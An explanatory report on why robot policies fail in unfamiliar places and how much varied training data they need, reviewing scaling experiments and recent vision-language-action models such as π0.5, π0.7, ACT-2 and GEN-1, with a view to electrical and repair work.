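In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether tasks damp errors by adding a small error to one movement in twelve simulated tasks and following the deviation for 24 steps. Along the recorded demonstrations, the deviation clearly shrank, by half or more, in at most 5.5% of states in any task. It clearly grew, at least doubling, in 3% to 31% of states, depending on the task. In the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Giving the policy a new observation after every step seldom turned a growing error into a shrinking one. But most of the growth came in the first few steps and then levelled off, so the errors did not explode as in the theory's worst case. An error that persists without exploding is harmless when a robot puts a cup on a table, but it may cause failure when the robot has to push a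 wire into a terminal.

Compounding error is also only part of why policies fail. The success of action chunking led many researchers to think it was the main problem. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, found that chunking does reduce compounding error, but that in many cases a policy choosing one movement at a time from a slightly old camera image does as well. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, point to the demonstrators' memory as another cause. People act partly on what they saw earlier, and a policy that sees only the latest one or two images cannot imitate that. On a simulated furniture-assembly task, how long the robot should move before looking again depended much more on this memory gap than on compounding error. Policies with a long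 enough memory did best when they looked again after every movement.

### Conditions too rare to have appeared

A robot may also fail because the house contains something that its training data lacked altogether. It seems impossible to say how often this will happen, since nobody can count what they have not seen. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, gives an estimate all the same. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about

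N₁ / N,

where N is the number of observations so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

We can see why by leaving out each of the N observations in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the others. The kind is missing only when the observation is the only one of its kind, which happens N₁ times.

Imagine an electrician who logs the cause of 200 repair calls.

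| How often the cause appears in the log | Number of causes | Number of calls |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times or more | 4 | 112 |
| 5 to 19 times | 4 | 36 |
| 2 to 4 times | 8 | 22 |
| Once | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 46 | 200 |

Four causes account for more than half of the 200 calls, but 30 calls had a cause that appears only once in the log. The next call therefore has about a 15% chance of having a cause that is not in the log (the standard error is about three percentage points). Over the next ten calls, the chance of at least one new cause is about 80%. A robot perfectly trained on all 46 causes in the log would still meet an unfamiliar one on roughly one call in seven.

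More data lowers the estimate, sometimes slowly. If the electrician logged another 200 calls and then had 48 causes that appeared once, the estimate would be 48/400, or 12%. Doubling the number of calls would have cut the estimate by a fifth. How fast it falls depends on how many rare causes there are, and new causes would level off much sooner in a log from a car factory.

The estimate assumes that the next call comes from the same mixture of houses as the last 200. If the electrician built the log on a 1990s estate and then moves to a street of Victorian terraces, the true share of surprises will probably be higher, and the electrician can't tell from the log how much higher. A company that trains its robots in one city and sells them in another has the same problem.

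The result also depends on how finely the electrician sorts the causes. "Loose connection" might count as one kind or twenty, based on where the connection is and what covers it. For a robot, the sensible rule is to count two cases as separate kinds if they require different actions. Even then, the robot may be able to handle a new kind of fault with skills it already has. If it handled half of the new kinds, it would fail on about 7.5% of calls because of unfamiliar causes, in addition to its ordinary errors.

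### Familiar conditions in new combinations

A house can be new to a robot even if nothing in it is rare, because the combination of features can be new. Suppose a wiring job varies in six ways (wall material, cable type, box depth, number of bends, access and lighting) and each can take eight values. That gives 8⁶ = 262,144 possible jobs. Recording one demonstration of each, at ten minutes per demonstration, would take about 44,000 hours.

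A robot might need only 43 cases if each factor has its own separate effect on the right action. These are one ordinary job, plus the jobs made by changing one of its six factors at a time to each of that factor's seven other values, which gives 1 + 6 × 7 = 43. A robot that has learned what brick requires and what a deep box requires can then combine the two to handle a deep box in brick, which it has never seen.

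This assumes that the factors do not interact, meaning that the effect of one does not depend on the value of another. If they interact in pairs, each pair needs its own cases. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 7 × 7 = 49 combinations away from the base values, so the total rises to 43 + 735 = 778. Interactions among three factors at a time would raise it to 7,638. That is still a small fraction of the 262,144 possible combinations, but the total grows quickly with each level of interaction.

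A learner that has seen the effects of two changes separately can badly mispredict their combined effect. For example, when a cable is pulled through a pipe, each bend multiplies the force needed by e^(μθ), ignoring the cable's weight, where μ is the friction between cable and pipe and θ is the angle of the bend in radians. With low friction (μ = 0.2) and one right-angled bend, the factor is 1.4. Raising μ to 0.5 makes it 2.2, while keeping μ at 0.2 and having four such bends makes it 3.5. A learner that added the two increases would predict a factor of about 4.3 for a pipe with high friction and four bends. The true factor is 23, which is enough to jam or tear the cable.

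A learner that had worked out the rule that friction multiplies angle would get the right answer from the same three cases. So whether the robot can recombine its experience depends on what it learned from the examples as well as on how many there were. Factors that only change how a scene looks, such as wall colour and lighting, should combine fairly easily. Recombination should fail most often where factors affect the same physical quantity, such as force, clearance or reach, and where two difficulties that are manageable separately exceed a limit together. For example, an arm may be able to fit through a narrow hatch and to reach a distant box, but not to reach that box through that hatch.

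Present-day policies often fail to recombine what they have learned even without such physical traps. In *VLS*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026) describe policies that can place an object in the middle of a table but hesitate, collide or miss near its edge. They argue that the robot has the skill but lacks a way to fit it to the new layout. To test this, they left the policy unchanged and had a model trained on images and text write a formula that scores movements by how well they suit the scene. They then used the scores to steer the policy towards better movements. This raised success by up to 31 percentage points on one simulated benchmark and up to 13 on another, so the policy already had some of the ability it seemed to lack. However, the scores concern positions and instructions, and would not help with a stiff cable.

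How near a given policy comes to needing 43 cases rather than 262,144 is a question for experiments that vary the training data.

### A general limit on error in a new place

Theorists have also tried to bound the error in a new place without listing the ways in which it differs. The best-known result is by Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. It concerns models that make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a cable is safe to touch. For any model h in a class H of possible models,

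error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ.

The first term on the right is the model's error in the old place, where the training data was collected. The second term, ½d, measures how different the two places are for models of this class. Any two models in the class disagree at some rate in the old place and at some rate in the new one, and ½d is the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of models. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-place and new-place error that any single model in the class can achieve.

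λ captures a difficulty that more data from the old place cannot cure. A black wire is normally live in American house wiring and neutral in older British wiring. A rule that goes by colour alone must be wrong in one country or the other, however many American houses went into the training data. A robot that also uses a voltage tester has a larger class of rules to choose from, and one of those can be right in both.

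The bound is nearly useless for predicting how a particular robot will perform. Suppose the old error is 2%, ½d is 0.6 and λ is 3%. The bound then allows an error of up to 65% in the new house, but the true error could still be 2%. The bound is usually even looser for large neural networks, because the class is likely to contain two networks that agree on every picture from one house and disagree on every picture from the next. A different wall colour is enough to make this possible. In that case ½d is 1 and the bound exceeds 100%, just as it would if the houses had different wiring systems.

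Calculating λ also requires knowing the right decisions in the new house, which are unknown. The bound covers only one decision at a time, but a wiring job takes dozens, and early ones change what the robot sees later. To find out how often a robot will succeed in unfamiliar houses, a contractor has to try it in a sample of them.

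## How much variety a robot needs in its training data

To learn how variety in the training data affects a robot's success, researchers train copies of a policy on data from different numbers of places and test each copy somewhere new. Several groups have done this since 2024, mostly with household chores. Success in unfamiliar rooms rises with the number of rooms in the training data, and a few dozen rooms are enough for a simple chore. None of these groups has measured this effect for wiring or plumbing.

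### Thirty-two rooms

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They collected demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they could record in any room without a robot. The two main tasks were pouring water from a bottle into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its mat. For each task, they recorded about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each place. They trained separate policies on data from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of those places, and tested each policy 40 times across eight new places with new objects. The study used more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 attempts by real robots.

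Testers gave points for each stage of a task, which they converted to a score between 0 and 1. Let Y be the shortfall (1 minus the score) and X the number of training places. The results roughly followed a power law,

Y = β · X^α,

where β and α are constants fitted to the data and α is negative. Under such a law, every doubling of the number of places cuts the shortfall by the same proportion. The law also held when only the objects varied or only the rooms. New objects were easier to cope with than new rooms: after training on eight objects, the policies scored above 0.8 on objects they had never seen.

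Repeating a task in the same place soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 places, scores levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place. Lin and colleagues then used 32 places and 50 demonstrations in each to teach two more tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. Across the four tasks, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts in new places with new objects, although each policy could do only one task.

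Lin and colleagues calculated from the fitted law that a mouse policy would need 1,191 places to reach a score of 0.99. They did not test this prediction, which rests on six data points between 1 and 32 places. They considered adding a permanent error to the formula for failures that more places cannot fix, such as a gripper that sometimes slips, but six points were too few to justify it. Leaving it out matters a great deal for extrapolation, as two hypothetical robots show.

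| Training places | Shortfall under a plain power law | Shortfall with a permanent error of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1,191 | 0.012 | 0.034 |

Forty attempts are too few to distinguish a shortfall of 0.20 from one of 0.18, so an experiment with up to 32 places would not show a difference between these robots. At 1,191 places, one robot's shortfall is almost three times the other's.

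A later experiment casts some doubt on the power law. In *Choose What to Manipulate*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) taught robots to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks, using between one and 16 classes of object, and tested each policy 480 times on new objects in a new place. More classes always helped, but the gains shrank. On both tasks, an exponential curve fitted the shortfall better than a power law or a curve with a permanent error. But each task had only five data points, and the curves diverge beyond 16 classes. An exponential fall would soon bring the shortfall close to zero, while a permanent error would keep it well above zero.

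### A hundred homes

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, ran a similar experiment with two-armed mobile robots and longer chores. Its paper *π0.5* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model of the same name, since succeeded by π0.7. The company trained versions of π0.5 on mobile-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. It used the same number of training examples for each version, so only the variety of places differed. The robots then had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The score was the share of steps completed.

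Average scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The model trained on 104 locations did about as well as one the company trained on data from the test rooms themselves. For these chores, data from roughly a hundred homes made an unfamiliar home almost as easy as a familiar one. Tests in three real homes gave similar results. However, all the tasks were in the training data, so the experiment measured how well the robot handled new rooms, not new tasks.

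The hundred homes were also not enough by themselves. They supplied about 400 hours of recordings, and π0.5 learned from much more besides: fixed robot arms in other homes, various robots in laboratories, and images and text from the web. A model that trained on the mobile-robot data alone did much worse, even when that data came from the test rooms. To see what each source contributed, the company removed one at a time and asked the robot to move a named object into a drawer or sink. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the web page that accompanies the paper, gives these scores:

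| Training data | Familiar kinds of object: picked the right one | Familiar kinds: moved it correctly | New kinds of object: picked the right one | New kinds: moved it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| Without laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| Without fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

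All four columns come from kitchens the robot had never seen. "New" objects, such as a funnel or a pill bottle, are of kinds missing from the robot training data. The full model did better on new kinds than on familiar ones, probably because the new items were easier to handle, so comparisons are most useful within a column. In each trial the robot chose among five objects, and the right one lay farthest away. A robot that ignored the instruction would have picked the right object about 20% of the time. The version trained without data from fixed arms in other homes picked it 33% of the time, so it hardly followed instructions about new kinds of object.

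Web data mattered only for unfamiliar kinds of object, while data from other robots mattered in every case. This fits Gao and colleagues' suspicion that images and text teach a model little about how to move. Recordings of movement do teach that, even when they come from a different robot. For electrical work, catalogues and manuals would help a robot recognise an unusual make of fuse board, but someone would still have to record the movements needed to wire it.

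### Twenty-five hundred simulated kitchens

Simulation offers far more places than any company could visit. Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues (2026) built *RoboCasa365*, a benchmark of 365 kitchen tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens. They trained a model on simple tasks and tested it in ten other kitchens. It succeeded in 29.6% of attempts after training in 5 kitchens, 39.6% after 25 and 44.7% after all 2,500. If the failure rate had kept falling along the power law through the first two results, success would have reached about 61% with 2,500 kitchens.

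The 2,500 kitchens are less varied than their number suggests, which may explain part of the gap. They combine 50 floor plans, copied from American homes for sale, with 50 styles of fittings. Going from 5 to 25 kitchens added only new styles, while going to 2,500 added 45 floor plans. A law based on the number of environments therefore depends on how much they differ, just as the estimate of unseen repair faults depends on how finely the electrician sorts them.

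Variety of tasks helped too, especially with new tasks. Nasiriany and colleagues pretrained one model on 50 tasks and another on 300, then gave each 50 demonstrations of every new multi-step task. The 50-task model completed 23.8% of attempts and the 300-task model 32.3%, compared with 11.2% for a model without pretraining. Adding 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations of simple tasks lowered the 300-task model's success rate to 22.7%. The generated demonstrations varied in quality, and they made the data about five times as large without adding any new tasks.

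When given no demonstrations of a new multi-step task, the best of four models succeeded in 4.4% of attempts. Success rates have improved quickly, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a model that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi described in July 2026, reached 32.1% on the same group of tasks.

### Hundreds of thousands of hours

Companies have since collected far more recordings, again mostly with hand-held grippers. The report on *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes more than 100,000 hours from homes, shops, offices, industrial sites and outdoor spaces. Its scaling experiment used about 20,000 of those hours. Each version of the model was pretrained on part of this data, given the same further training on robots, and then tested on tidying shoes, packing bags, organising tables and tidying sofas in unseen places with unseen objects.

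| Hours of pretraining data | Success in unseen places |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

Xiaomi emphasises that the curve has not flattened, but it is shallow. Between 2,500 and 20,000 hours, each doubling of the data removed about a fifth of the failures. At that rate, reaching a 99% success rate would take some 15 further doublings, or about 650 million hours. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measured range, and larger models also help. At 20,000 hours, a model with about twice as many parameters succeeded in 79% of attempts. Even so, more recordings of the same sort are unlikely to be enough by themselves to produce the reliability that a house with fifty electrical connections needs.

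Robots improve faster when they practise the particular job. Generalist AI's November 2025 company announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes a model trained on 270,000 hours of object handling recorded in thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. More pretraining raised its success rate on real robots, and the best results, up to 99% in some cases, came from models also trained on more than 550 hours of recordings of the target tasks. A factory can record that many hours of its own tasks, but this isn't possible for a one-off repair such as fixing a burst pipe.

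The announcement also reports a power law, L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where L is the error in predicting the next movement after further training on the target task, D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are fitted constants. This error is a doubtful substitute for success. Lin and colleagues found that it often did not match how well a robot performed, because a small error at the moment of contact can ruin a task, while a large one in mid-air may do no harm. The law is useful for deciding how much data to buy, but it does not predict the share of new houses in which a robot would finish the job.

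### From homes to trades

In the experiments so far, the training and test rooms came from much the same range of places. A policy trained to pour water in 32 rooms was tested in a new room that differed from those about as much as they differed from one another. The curves predict performance in more rooms of that sort, but a house under repair differs in ways that chores seldom involve.

| What varies on a worksite | Why recordings of chores seldom show it |
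|---|---|
| What lies behind walls and under floors | Nobody opens a wall to tidy a room |
| Rust, brittle insulation, swollen timber | Chores mostly involve things in working order |
| Stiffness of a cable, tightness of a screw | A camera does not measure force |
| Wet plaster, missing floors, other trades at work | Kitchens and bedrooms are finished |
| Cuts and holes that nobody can undo | People can empty a sink and start again |

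The collections behind GEN-0 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 include workplaces, so some of these conditions may appear in them, but neither company's scaling curves show the effect of each condition separately. Variety of one kind does not always make up for a lack of another. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), practice with more kinds of object improved a policy on both new objects and new scenes, but practice with a single object in more scenes hardly helped with new objects, even after 16 scenes. New objects need new grips, which a robot does not learn by handling the same object in different places. By the same reasoning, training in a thousand more living rooms would do little to help a robot strip a cable if it had never practised that task.

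Training data must come from many houses to include rare features. If one house in 200 has a certain obsolete type of cable, a collection of 104 homes would have a 59% chance of having none. If the robot had to meet the cable in 32 houses, the number of places Lin and colleagues used for each task, the collectors would need about 6,400 houses. The same houses would also cover every other equally common feature. A firm whose hundred electricians each visit two houses a day would reach 6,400 houses in under seven weeks.

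Timing would be harder, since somebody has to be recording when the wall is open. A person can also refill a bottle and pour fifty times, but a plumber mends a broken pipe only once. Repair data would therefore consist of one demonstration from each of very many places. That may be a good mixture, because repetition added little in the experiments, but even the smallest data sets of Lin and colleagues had about four demonstrations per place.

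Precision is a further reason to doubt the extrapolation. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robots to push a square peg into a hole and varied the clearance, P, from 10 down to 4 millimetres. The number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate followed

log N = m/(P − c) + n,

where m and n are fitted constants and c is the tightest clearance that the whole system can reach, here 2.35 millimetres. As P approaches c, the need for data explodes. If tightening the clearance from 10 to 6 millimetres took ten times as many demonstrations, tightening it from 6 to 4 would take about 200 times as many again. A wire often has less than a millimetre to spare in its terminal. According to this formula, a robot with that c could not learn the job from any number of demonstrations. Xu and colleagues lowered c by adding a camera on the robot's wrist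 and by using better demonstrations, so for fine work an improved robot may be worth more than another thousand houses.

### Can anyone gather enough data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap". A person would need about that long to read the text that trains large language models, and no comparable collection of robot movements exists. If these are years of round-the-clock reading, they equal nearly 900 million hours. GEN-0's 270,000 hours equal 31 years. Generalist AI was adding 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, and at that pace it would need about 1,700 years to reach 900 million.

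Generalist AI nevertheless titled part of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The two positions conflict less than they seem, because nobody has shown that robots need as much training data as language models. π0.5 coped with new homes after training on far less. Generalist AI also expected its data collection to speed up.

Recording people instead of robots speeds up data collection the most. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person video of skilled work, cites an earlier project, EgoMimic, in which an hour yielded 1,400 demonstrations by hand but only 135 by robot. Human recordings can also train robots better. In *HumanEgo* (2026), a policy for serving bread succeeded in 95% of attempts after learning from 30 minutes of human video, and in 65% after 30 minutes of robot recordings. DexWild, another project cited in *HubEgo-100K*, had a 68.5%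 success rate in unseen places when its training data included human recordings from 93 environments, nearly four times the rate with robot data alone. Too high a proportion of human data made the DexWild robot worse, so it still needed some robot recordings.

Models have improved steadily when trained on more human video. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that the error in predicting human movements fell in proportion to the logarithm of the hours of video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. The paper finds no diminishing returns, which is true for each doubling, but each additional hour contributed less than the one before, since going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours brought the same gain as going from 5,000 to 10,000. The gains also reach real robots. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four tasks rose with every increase in human video up to 7,831 hours, while the amount of robot data stayed the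 same.

Sceptics object that more demonstrations may be the wrong kind of data. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) argues that people are so practised at handling things that they rarely get into the awkward positions a robot does, so even a vast collection of demonstrations would leave those positions out. This is the drift problem again, in which a robot strays from the path its demonstrators showed. The paper proposes letting surfaces guide the movement, as the rim of a keyhole guides a key, and having the robot expand on one human demonstration by itself.

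Goldberg's remedy is to use conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collect data while they work. As *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, existing scaling laws mostly concern training before a robot goes to work, and do not directly describe a robot that turns each job into skills for the next. The remedy is also somewhat circular for the building trades, because robots would have to be working on sites before they could learn there.

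Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot-vacuum maker iRobot, objects that video leaves out touch. People rely on their fingertips to feel when a grip is slipping or a screw thread has crossed, and a camera doesn't record those sensations. The best counter-evidence comes from *Motus2* (2026), in which a robot screwed in a light bulb on 90% of 20 attempts. Its model had learned from human video, then from robot data, and finally from demonstrations of the task itself. Without the robot data, the model succeeded 55% of the time, and without the human video as well, it never succeeded. So video can teach much of a task that depends on contact, at least when practice on the robot follows.

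Fitting a light bulb is a forgiving task because the socket guides the thread and the light shows when the job is done. A terminal screw gives no such signal, and a loose one can look the same as a tight one. Video from an electrician's head camera would show the screwdriver turning and stopping, but not how tight the screw was.

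## How recent robot models do in places and on tasks they have not seen

The best robot models of 2026 fold laundry in unfamiliar homes with very few failures. They can also attempt some chores nobody trained them to do, though they fail at these much more often. What a success rate means for a one-off worksite depends on whether the place, the objects, the task or the robot's body was new in the test. It also depends on who ran the test, since most figures come from the companies that built the models.

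### How a vision-language-action model works

Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a successor to π0.5, in April 2026. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that many vision-language-action models share in outline. The design starts with a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. π0.7 uses Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An attached network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, converts the larger network's encoding of the scene into robot movements.

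The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, with up to six earlier frames from each camera. It also receives the robot's joint positions and some text. It outputs an action chunk of 50 movement commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then computes a new chunk from fresh images, so the robot can correct its course two or three times a second.

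The action expert produces a chunk by starting from random numbers and refining them in five rounds, a method called flow matching. Demonstrators often do the same task in different ways, such as gripping a cup by the handle in one recording and by the rim in another. A network that predicted the average would close the gripper somewhere in between, but random starting points let the model produce one grip or the other.

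Training follows the usual formula for learning from demonstrations, with a chunk of actions in place of a single action. In Physical Intelligence's earlier models, the context c was a short description of the task, and π0.7 adds a description of how to do it.

| Part of the context | What it contains | Setting when the robot works |
|---|---|---|
| Task and current step | "Clean the kitchen", then "open the fridge door" | A person or a second model supplies each step |
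| Subgoal images | What the cameras should see shortly | An image model draws them |
| Speed | Length of the recording | Faster than most recordings of the task |
| Quality | A score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | Whether the robot errs in this stretch | Always "false" |
| Control mode | Joint positions or gripper position | An engineer chooses |

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes make poor recordings usable. Developers usually discard clumsy or failed attempts, because a policy imitates whatever it trains on. If each recording is labelled, the model can learn from the bad ones which movements go with a low score, and engineers can then ask it for a high score. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry, training models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, with and without labels. The labelled models improved as the data grew, even though the average quality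 of the data fell, whereas more data could make the unlabelled models worse. Such labels would be useful for recordings from building sites and repairs, which would be full of false starts.

Subgoal images supply detail that words leave out, such as where to grip the handle when the instruction is "Open the fridge door". A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates an image of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, and generates a new one whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed. Because this model was also trained on web images and video, it can generate scenes that no robot has recorded.

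### Unseen rooms, unusual instructions and a different robot

Physical Intelligence tested its own model, π0.7, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each of 14 scenarios, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as to tidy items, open furniture or wipe up a spill, and was scored on the share it followed. π0.7 scored well above π0.5 and π0.6. The rooms and the wording were new, but many of the movements would have resembled those in the training data.

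Other tests checked whether the robot would follow instructions that contradicted its training data. If robots always do the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on their recordings may ignore the instruction and do that instead. In the training data, robots clearing a table put rubbish in the rubbish bin and dishes in a separate bin. Ai and colleagues told the robot to do the reverse with 12 objects. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the recordings only showed food going from fridge to microwave. π0.7 did much better than the earlier models on both tasks, although it needed the subgoal images to succeed at the microwave task. A wiring robot would need the same ability in a country where wire colours differ from those in its training data.

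The company also tested π0.7 on a pair of UR5e arms, for which it had no recordings of laundry folding. It had recorded most of its folding on small, light two-armed robots, while the UR5e arms are longer, heavier industrial machines. π0.7 folded T-shirts with the UR5e arms in 80% of attempts. It gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the larger arms better than the tilted grip that operators of the small robots had often used.

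For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators steered the same arms remotely, making three attempts each without practice. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points for partial progress, while the model earned 85.6%. Thirty attempts can't produce a success rate of 80.6%, so one of these figures must be slightly off. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower. Any of them could have folded the shirt by hand almost every time, so their score partly reflects how awkward the arms are to steer.

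### Tasks missing from the training data

π0.7 could do some short new tasks from an instruction alone. It pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones, although the company had collected no robot data for these tasks. To see where this ability came from, Ai and colleagues trained one version without the fifth of the robot data that had the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. Removing the varied data hurt performance on new tasks far more, which fits the earlier finding that variety matters more than volume.

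The robot needed help with longer tasks. Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, emptying an air fryer and toasting a bagel involve several stages and take up to five minutes. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a post that accompanies the paper, reports that when the robot was told only to load the sweet potato, it made a few false starts, then did part of the task but did not finish.

The robot did much better when a person coached it with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The company then used those instructions to train the second model, which supplies each step, and the robot repeated five such tasks about as well without a coach as with one. Nobody steered the arms at any point.

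In BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*, a researcher named Shi recalls an early air fryer experiment that succeeded 5% of the time. The rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour refining how it explained the task. The low score therefore understated what the robot could do, but the rewording added half an hour of set-up. An electrician coaching a robot through an unusual fuse board would spend that time on site, and would recover it only if other houses had similar boards.

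A language model might eventually replace the human coach. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested language models as supervisors of a vision-language-action model. Supervision lowered performance overall, though with the best supervisors the robot model did nearly as well as it did alone. On tasks the robot model could not do alone, the strongest supervisors improved the results.

Across the paper, success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks and new pairings of task and robot. These groups are not clearly separate. When the company searched its data for air fryers, it found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some related examples in a public collection. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that skills used in the "unseen" tasks may appear elsewhere in the data under another name, and argue that generalisation consists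 of recombining such skills. It matters little to a contractor whether the robot invents a movement or reuses one, but a robot that recombines old skills should fail when a job needs a skill that its data lacks, such as stripping a brittle cable.

Gao and colleagues have tried to automate the check for novelty by comparing tests with training data. When applied to a collection of more than a million demonstrations, their method flagged some tests as new because people appeared in the background, though earlier researchers had labelled those tests familiar. The method is not yet dependable for every task. With the best of three AI models making the comparisons, it classified 92.5% of pick-and-place tests correctly but only 64% of dress-folding tests, where the differences were harder to see.

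### A familiar chore in unfamiliar homes

The strongest result in unfamiliar places is for one chore, folding laundry. Sunday, a company, is developing a home robot called Memo. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts (99.1%) in homes that were not in the training data. The garments ranged from leggings to blouses, in sizes up to 8XL, and started in baskets, in piles or on the floor. The company collected no data in the test homes and did not adjust the model between them.

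Sunday ran and graded the test itself, but it declared the range of garments and rooms in advance, fixed the scoring rules, had a second person review every grade, and published the videos. The stated margin of error of 0.3 percentage points is calculated as if every fold were independent. Folds in the same home share a bed, a room and lighting, so the true uncertainty about performance in a new home is larger.

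Another experiment at Sunday shows that tests in familiar rooms can be misleading. The company trained versions of the model on different shares of its general data, then gave each the same further training on folding. It tested them in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with 50 attempts for each figure.

| Share of general data used | Success in familiar conditions | Success in unfamiliar conditions |
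|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A robot trained without general data almost never failed in the rooms it had practised in but was nearly useless elsewhere. With all the data, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar rooms disappeared, although 50 successes in 50 attempts are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. Once the gap is small, a company can improve the robot on its own premises and expect the gains to carry over to customers' homes. Construction robots would benefit in the same way, provided that a developer's test building contains the difficulties of real ones.

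Errors matter less in laundry than in wiring. Under Sunday's scoring, a fold lost no points for edges that differed by up to two inches, and a person can refold a badly folded shirt. At a 99.1% success rate per garment, about one in four 30-garment loads would contain at least one failed fold, which a household could live with. The robot took a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds per garment.

ACT-2's test covered new homes and garments but not new tasks. In a smaller test, Sunday gave each of four copies of the model one demonstration of a different folding technique, and each copy then used its technique on a garment that was not in that training. The model is also learning to vacuum, make coffee and fasten zips, but Sunday has not yet tested these skills to the same standard.

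### New tasks after an hour, five minutes or one demonstration

Generalist, the company behind GEN-0, has concentrated on new tasks. In April 2026 it announced GEN-1, a model pretrained on half a million hours of human activity recorded with wearable devices. The pretraining included no robot data, so the model had to adapt to each task and to the robot's body at once. About one hour of robot data per task was enough for this. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, compared with an average of 64% for GEN-0 and 19% for a model without pretraining.

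GEN-1 also folded 86 T-shirts in a row and packed blocks 1,800 times in a row without human help. Long runs like these are good evidence of reliability at one workstation but little evidence of how the robot would do elsewhere, because it stays at its bench and the same objects keep arriving. Generalist acknowledges that not all the tasks it tried reached 99%, and that some uses would need even higher rates.

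Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a much quicker way to teach a task. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of video and movement in its working memory. Someone inserts a recording of one demonstration, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, into that memory, and the robot attempts the task with no change to the model's parameters. Across ten short tasks, such as opening jars, working zips and taking money out of a wallet, the robot succeeded 59% of the time.

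Brief further training raised this to 83%. Generalist used five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and ten gradient steps, which are small parameter adjustments that reduce the model's error on the examples. Earlier robot models could need tens of thousands of steps. The ten steps changed the parameters by less than 0.15%, which suggests that the model already had most of the skill.

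The lightly trained robots also coped with conditions outside their demonstrations. One had trained on sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a dustpan instead, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The most similar recordings that Generalist found in its pretraining data were not much like this. The company did not deliberately add the ten tasks in the main test to that data, but they may still have been there.

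If a robot can learn from one example, an electrician could wire one socket in a room and have the robot wire the other eleven. In the earlier formula for cost per job, F/n + v, the set-up cost F would cover only a few seconds of a skilled person's time. Reliability is the obstacle. Without retries, a robot that completes 83% of short actions would get through ten in a row about 16% of the time, and one that completes 59% would do so about once in 200 tries.

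### What was new in each test

| Model and test | What was new | Preparation for the task or place | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.7, folding a shirt | Robot body | None on that body | 80% |
| π0.7, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | Task, or its pairing with a robot | None | 60–80% |
| ACT-2, folding laundry | Homes and garments | Practice on the company's premises, none in the test homes | 99.1% |
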